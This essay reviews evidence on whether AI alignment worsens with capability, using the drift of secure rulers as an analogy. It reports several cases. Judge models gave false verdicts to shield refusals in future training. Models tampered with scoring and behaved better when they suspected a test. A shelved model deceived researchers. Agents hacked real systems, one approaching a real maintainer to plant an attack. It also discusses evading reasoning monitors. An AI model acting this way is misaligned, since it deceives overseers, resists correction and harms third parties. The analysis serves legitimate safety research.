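Later models have tried to influence the training of other models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, for example because it would have helped a government spy on its citizens. The judges only had to decide whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

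The researchers told the judges that developers would use transcripts marked "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74.4%. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a wrong answer would discourage the refusals, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. In their written reasoning, some judges acknowledged the refusal and said they were giving the false answer to protect it.

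Svolik recounts that Hafez al-Assad of Syria spent his last years removing people who might have blocked his son's path to the presidency. He could not benefit from this after his death, but he could influence what came next. The judges likewise acted to preserve a kind of conduct in future models, although nobody had threatened to shut them down. Their motive is close to the one Omohundro described for resisting alteration, except that the judges' own parameters were not always at stake.

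The false answers became much rarer when the researchers let the judges decline to answer. Mythos Preview's rate fell to 4.4%, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a false answer in 26.7% of cases. In the original version, models from other companies gave false answers in 1% to 14% of cases. Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about issues that matter to Claude models, so these figures don't show that other companies' models are more honest in general.

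### Whether security would improve an AI system

If rulers behave badly because they fear losing power, those who cannot lose it should behave better. The thesis, by contrast, implies that an AI system becomes most dangerous once nobody can stop it. Evidence that secure power improves rulers' behavior would therefore count against the thesis, to the extent that rulers are a good guide to AI.

| Why conduct gets worse | While others can remove the agent | During a lull that it expects to end | When nobody can ever remove it |
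|---|---|---|---|
| Having power corrupts | Fairly good | Worse | Worst |
| Fear of losing power corrupts | Bad | Worst, if it can strike at its rivals | Best |
| It behaved well only because it had to | Good | Bad, if it would gain by acting | Bad, if its goals conflict with other people's |

The invented calculation from earlier shows how much this could matter. Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief in the thesis and thinks rulers who become secure would have a 20% chance of improving if it were true and a 40% chance if it were false. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, rulers would improve in 60 of the 300 where the thesis is true and 280 of the 700 where it is false. Learning that they do improve would lower the person's belief to 60 in 340, or about 18%.

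Nobody knows how secure power affects rulers, because the record is mixed and no ruler has been secure in Herd's sense. The fear explanation is more likely to make the history of bad rulers almost uninformative about AI, as the earlier calculation showed.

Even if safety calms human rulers, it might not calm an AI system. People's fear can fade when danger passes, but an agent that only calculates can still gain by raising its chance of survival from 99% to 99.9%, if the extra safety takes few enough resources. Perfect safety would remove its reason to attack people in self-defence, but it might still want their land or electricity. The secure ruler Herd describes treats people well because he already has some goodwill toward them, which an AI system may lack.

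Sudduth's finding suggests a more specific danger. An AI system might briefly escape supervision and expect its developers to find out and retrain it. Like a dictator just after a coup, it would have only a short time to act, and so a stronger reason to act than a system that was constantly supervised or permanently safe from retraining. This could happen at a moderate level of capability, well before any system could ignore people entirely.

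Another way to reduce the danger is to make losing power less harmful to whoever loses it. Ghana's 1992 constitution protected Jerry Rawlings and his colleagues from prosecution for their coups, and he left office when it required him to. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly because some models had, in tests, tried to avoid being replaced. That might reassure a system that wanted to continue existing, but not the agent that wanted to restore a forest, because it could not plant trees while its parameters were in storage.

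## What AI systems do as they become more capable

The history of rulers should matter less as evidence about AI wherever researchers can study AI systems themselves. Doctors once had good reason to predict from dogs that beta-blockers would affect the human heart, but the evidence from dogs hardly mattered once enough people had taken the drug. Developers have built many generations of models, each more capable than the last, so researchers can check whether conduct gets worse as capability grows.

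None of the human causes of drift in office, such as old age or fear of a coup, can explain a difference between a small language model and a larger one. Unlike historians studying presidents, researchers can also ask one model the same question thirty times or give two models an identical task.

No AI system has yet held secure power. Rulers are the only agents people have observed going from supervision to near impunity, so they are still weak evidence about how AI systems might change in the same transition. Writers also disagree about whether today's models are the kind of system the thesis concerns.

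### The claim that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Millidge pointed out that the reward model works well even though it is often only a small addition to the large network that generates the answers. If judging an answer takes so little extra machinery, it is probably easier than producing one.

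He sees the same gap elsewhere. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Most people can tell whether an imagined situation would be good, but few can bring it about. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Language models also learn human values very easily, because people write about them constantly.

Caution is another advantage, because a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to handle, because the system has to explore and hedge in exactly the right way to succeed.

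An agent can have preferences about things well beyond its abilities. In his review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes uses himself as an example. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one.

Most of Millidge's evidence concerns recognizing good conduct rather than choosing it. A swindler has to recognize honesty to imitate it, and Marcos presumably knew that the public treasury was not his own money. Soares already grants that models will answer moral questions well. A company that sells agents to finish tasks also has a reason to train away caution, because an agent that treats every unfamiliar step as bad will finish very little.

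Millidge admits he does not fully understand how developers would instil values in a system that acts largely from trained habit. He also warns that a system trained hard against a much weaker reward model may find answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly. This problem should grow with capability, since a more capable system finds more of the reward model's mistakes.

His argument weakens the old fear that a powerful AI would misunderstand what people want. But however good an AI is at moral judgement, that skill doesn't show whether it would act on what it understands.

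### Why Byrnes thinks current models cannot settle it

Byrnes's 2025 review explains the disagreement through a theory that for knowledge to grow, someone has to produce ideas, sort the good from the bad, and build on the good ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics without being given new information, because they can sense whether an idea is coherent.

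AI systems can teach themselves chess or formal proof because software can perfectly check every attempt. No such software exists for moral philosophy, military strategy or running a business. Byrnes expects future systems to learn to sort good ideas from bad in those fields too, build on the good ones, and then keep creating new situations for themselves.

He illustrates the danger with Ev, an invented demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago to have many descendants. She gives them a taste for sweet food and a desire to explore, tests them in Africa and is satisfied. When she returns in 2025, they are eating ice cream, exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Their skills carry over to every new situation, but nothing corrects them when they depart from her aims.

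Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems constantly. Byrnes accepts that close supervision would change the picture but doubts that it will last. People are involved at every step today partly because models need them to do the sorting and building, but an AI that ran a company would have to work out things nobody had foreseen. He calls the hope that good motives would survive this "neither fine-by-default nor doomed", though he leans towards pessimism overall. One solution he suggests is to give AI systems social and moral drives like ours and then accept whatever they come to want, as people already do with the next generation.

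One reader hoped that gradual progress would let developers learn from each generation of models before they built the next. Byrnes answered that those lessons would come from the wrong kind of progress. Language models had improved because people gave them more data, larger networks and better training, whereas humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains and no outside help. Byrnes calls the change to that kind of open-ended learning a "sharp left turn". He thinks it has not started, so he holds that observing today's models cannot resolve the dispute. The reader still thought it would be surprising if such a turn came without warning.

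Byrnes's reply implies that a well-behaved chatbot is no evidence against the thesis, because we can't infer from it how systems will behave after the turn. Anyone who accepts this also has to accept that a chatbot that blackmails an executive is no evidence for the thesis.

Byrnes's line between the two kinds of system has also become harder to draw. He wrote that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems (Scott Aaronson, October 2026, "The Mathocalypse"). Byrnes could answer that mathematics is the easy case because software can check proofs.

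Longer tasks are a harder case for Byrnes. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's mostly software tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on newer and harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. An agent that finishes such a task must discard some of its own bad ideas and build on the better ones, even if its parameters stay fixed. The behavior of 2026 models is therefore better evidence about the thesis than that of the models Byrnes was describing, though he could still call this evidence incomplete.

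### Ability, opportunity and goals

If a new model cheats more often than the old one on the same kind of test, it may be better at finding ways to cheat, it may have had more chances because the test or its permissions changed, or it may be more willing to cheat. Only in the last case has alignment failed to keep up with capability.

The table shows how different causes can produce similar scores. The numbers are invented, and each row covers 100 tasks.

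| Model | Tasks with a loophole | Loopholes noticed | Loopholes used | Cheating rate | Share used of those noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 10 | 5 | 5% | 50% |
| More able model | 40 | 30 | 15 | 15% | 50% |
| Old model, more loopholes | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Model with worse goals | 40 | 10 | 8 | 8% | 80% |
| More able model with better goals | 40 | 30 | 9 | 9% | 30% |

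The model in the last row cheats almost twice as often as the old one, but it turns down more than two thirds of the chances to cheat that it notices. Ranking by cheating rate alone would place it below the model with worse goals.

Opportunity is the easiest of these causes to isolate, because researchers can give the same model different tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), Von Arx, Chan and Barnes of METR counted how often OpenAI's o3 tampered with its scoring or exploited a flaw in it. It did so in 8 of 1,087 runs on one set of software tasks, so a developer who had run only those tasks would have concluded that o3 rarely cheats. On a set of AI research tasks, it did so in 39 of 128 runs. The researchers suggested that the rate was higher there because o3 could usually see the whole scoring program.

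Researchers can estimate a model's ability to find loopholes by openly asking it to find them. They can then infer its goals by comparing the loopholes it can find with those it uses. This works only if the model tries as hard when asked as it does on its own and doesn't hide what it has noticed.

Greater ability can also reduce cheating by letting a model finish more of its work honestly, just as a rich official has less need of bribes. A fall in cheating across generations therefore doesn't prove that models' goals have improved, and the same model might cheat again on tasks that are too hard for it.

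### Comparing sizes and generations

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from ability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues asked a model neutral questions to establish what it believed, then pressured it to say something else, for example by having it speak for a company with an embarrassing secret. They counted a false statement as a lie only if it contradicted the model's belief. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them. This supports a mild version of the thesis, in which alignment fails to improve as capability does, but not the idea that alignment collapses.

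Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor in a system card, the report they publish with the model. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 wrote code rigged to pass particular tests 67% less often, on average, than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In August 2025 OpenAI reported signs of deception in 4.8% of a sample of realistic conversations with o3, and in 2.1% with its more capable successor, GPT-5. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But it found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. That finding came mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to try, so it is evidence about the models' abilities more than their goals.

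The results of the earlier experiments on goal drift, permissions and vending-machine emails don't show a consistent direction either. If growing capability reliably damaged or improved alignment at current levels, they should.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models' errors come from consistently pursuing the wrong thing or from behaving erratically. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times, counting the error as bias if it kept choosing the same wrong answer and as variance if its answers scattered. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

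The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

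Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that walks step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, their errors from bias and variance both shrank, but bias fell much faster. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps, which is nearly the reverse of what Soares predicted.

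A power-hungry tyrant would be a poor analogy for systems like these, which fail more like an erratic official who makes a different mistake every week. But a rising share of variance does not show whether bias is growing or shrinking. With invented numbers, suppose a small model's error of 0.40 is half bias and half variance, while a large model's error of 0.10 is 0.04 bias and 0.06 variance. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 50% to 60%, even though bias falls by four fifths. If bias instead stayed at 0.20 while variance grew, the model would look more incoherent but be no less misaligned.

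The study also covers only tasks with a known right answer, and the researchers believe that training for those tasks rewarded roughly what people wanted. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, that flaw could come to dominate as other errors shrink. Soares and the Goodfire essay raise the same concern. Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. When the team averaged many answers from o4-mini to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. No amount of averaging would correct a consistently bad goal, and an agent acting in the world often can't use averaging because it can rarely take back its first attempt.

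OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests more directly how far alignment extends beyond training. Researchers trained a model on documents meant to make it either more aligned or less aligned. The documents changed its behavior in situations similar to those in the training, but the difference shrank as the situations became less similar. On more realistic tests of chat and agent work, both kinds of document led to about the same scores. The researchers call these early negative results and hope that other versions of the method will do better. The finding fits the first half of Soares's worry, that good conduct can be shallow, and is a reason for caution about the larger improvement that *Alignment Pretraining* reported for a small model. To support the thesis fully, researchers would also have to show that skills taught in a similar way generalize further.

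### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had launched that month. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's description of the model's safety results in its title. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, but that in internal tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond the tasks it had been given.

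This is the most obvious recent case of a more capable model behaving worse, but all three explanations fit it, so it supports the thesis less than it first seems to. A model that works longer without help takes more steps, so it has more chances to overstep. A model that is better at using software can open applications that its predecessor could not. And the extra training that made the model more independent may have rewarded finishing the job so strongly that the model gave less weight to staying within bounds.

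To tell whether ability, opportunity or goals explain the misconduct, a researcher would want to give GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 the same tasks with the same permissions, and count misconduct per opportunity as well as per task. Deceiving the researchers is the hardest part to explain by ability or opportunity alone, because GPT-6 Astra could surely write a false sentence and had plenty of occasions to do so. Goals, or something that works like them, therefore seem to be part of the explanation.

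GPT-6 Astra broke restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Astra did so badly that OpenAI shelved it, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026, "AI #195"). If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra, misconduct fell, rose and fell again while capability kept rising. That would suggest that differences in how OpenAI trained each model, rather than capability itself, caused the changes. The same pattern could also appear if the newest model had learned to recognize the tests.

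The decision also reveals a bias in the public record. System cards describe models that developers chose to release, so a developer that holds back its worst-behaved models will seem to make steady progress. If OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra quietly, anyone comparing its released models would have seen no setback. The historical record of rulers has the opposite bias, because the worst of them became famous.

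### Safe because weak

Anthropic publishes reports on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the report.

Anthropic's argument addresses each of the three explanations. The company says its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities and are very unlikely to have severe bad goals that show up in all situations but that nobody has noticed. It also says its safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations.

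METR's staff reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

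The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues write that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer with something to lose usually favors the host, which makes the criticism more credible.

METR's reasoning matters more for the thesis than its verdict. A country may be safe from an ambitious colonel because he is loyal, because the courts would stop him, or because he commands only forty men. METR judged that Anthropic's models were safe mostly for the third kind of reason, which is that their capabilities were limited. That protection weakens as capabilities grow. At the rate METR measured, time horizons would have more than doubled between mid-July and late November, so the verdict on July's models is weak evidence about later ones.

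METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI would speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but thinks the models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Such thresholds are also getting harder to measure because, according to the blogger's guide, models now score about as high as possible on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks.

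This is the closest the evidence comes to the situation Soares describes, in which everyone is safe until capability grows, but it doesn't confirm his prediction. METR found too little evidence to conclude that the models' goals were good, but it did not find that they were bad. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own case that abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale", so the company does not rule out something like a sharp left turn.

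### When a model suspects a test

All of these measurements rely on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. That assumption weakens as models improve, because recognizing a test is a skill. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

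AI models can behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI models to follow written rules against deceiving people. The rate of covert misconduct, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing poor work, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The trained models also reasoned more often that they were in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models misbehaved less if they were made to reason that they were in a test and more if they were made to reason that they were not. Part of the improvement therefore came from caution under observation, a small-scale version of the King Lear problem.

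Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old model misbehaves in 10% of all situations and never recognizes a test. A new model recognizes two thirds of tests. It misbehaves in 12% of the situations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. The developers would measure a fall in misbehavior from 10% to 4%, even though behavior in real use had become slightly worse. A system card with those figures would appear to support Millidge, although the change in the model's behavior would be evidence for Soares.

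OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains which of its alignment tests the company built only after training, so that the model could not have practised on them. It also reports how often the model reasons about how a grader will judge it. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the published tests, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control.

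A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests, and the testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but the simulation was connected to the internet by mistake.

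Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It selected only 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for closer review, chiefly because they showed signs of internet access. Most of the rest offered no comparable opportunity, so four cases in 481 million understates how often such cases occur when the opportunity exists.

Misconduct was much more frequent when agents had more opportunity. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, using agents that could reach the live internet, and found 19 unsanctioned actions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, according to the institute's paper as quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Mythos 5 tried to solve its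 challenge by slipping an attack into software that others rely on. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached the volunteer who maintained a real project. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm.

The institute could not establish how far the model realized that it was dealing with real people. If Mythos 5 thought the volunteer was part of the exercise, it was doing what the testers had asked, but outside the exercise. If it knew the volunteer was real, it was willing to deceive a stranger to finish a task. Its actions and the danger to the volunteer would be the same in both cases, but only the second would be evidence about its goals. The main way to tell the cases apart is to read the model's written reasoning, which becomes less reliable as models get better at evading the monitors that read it.
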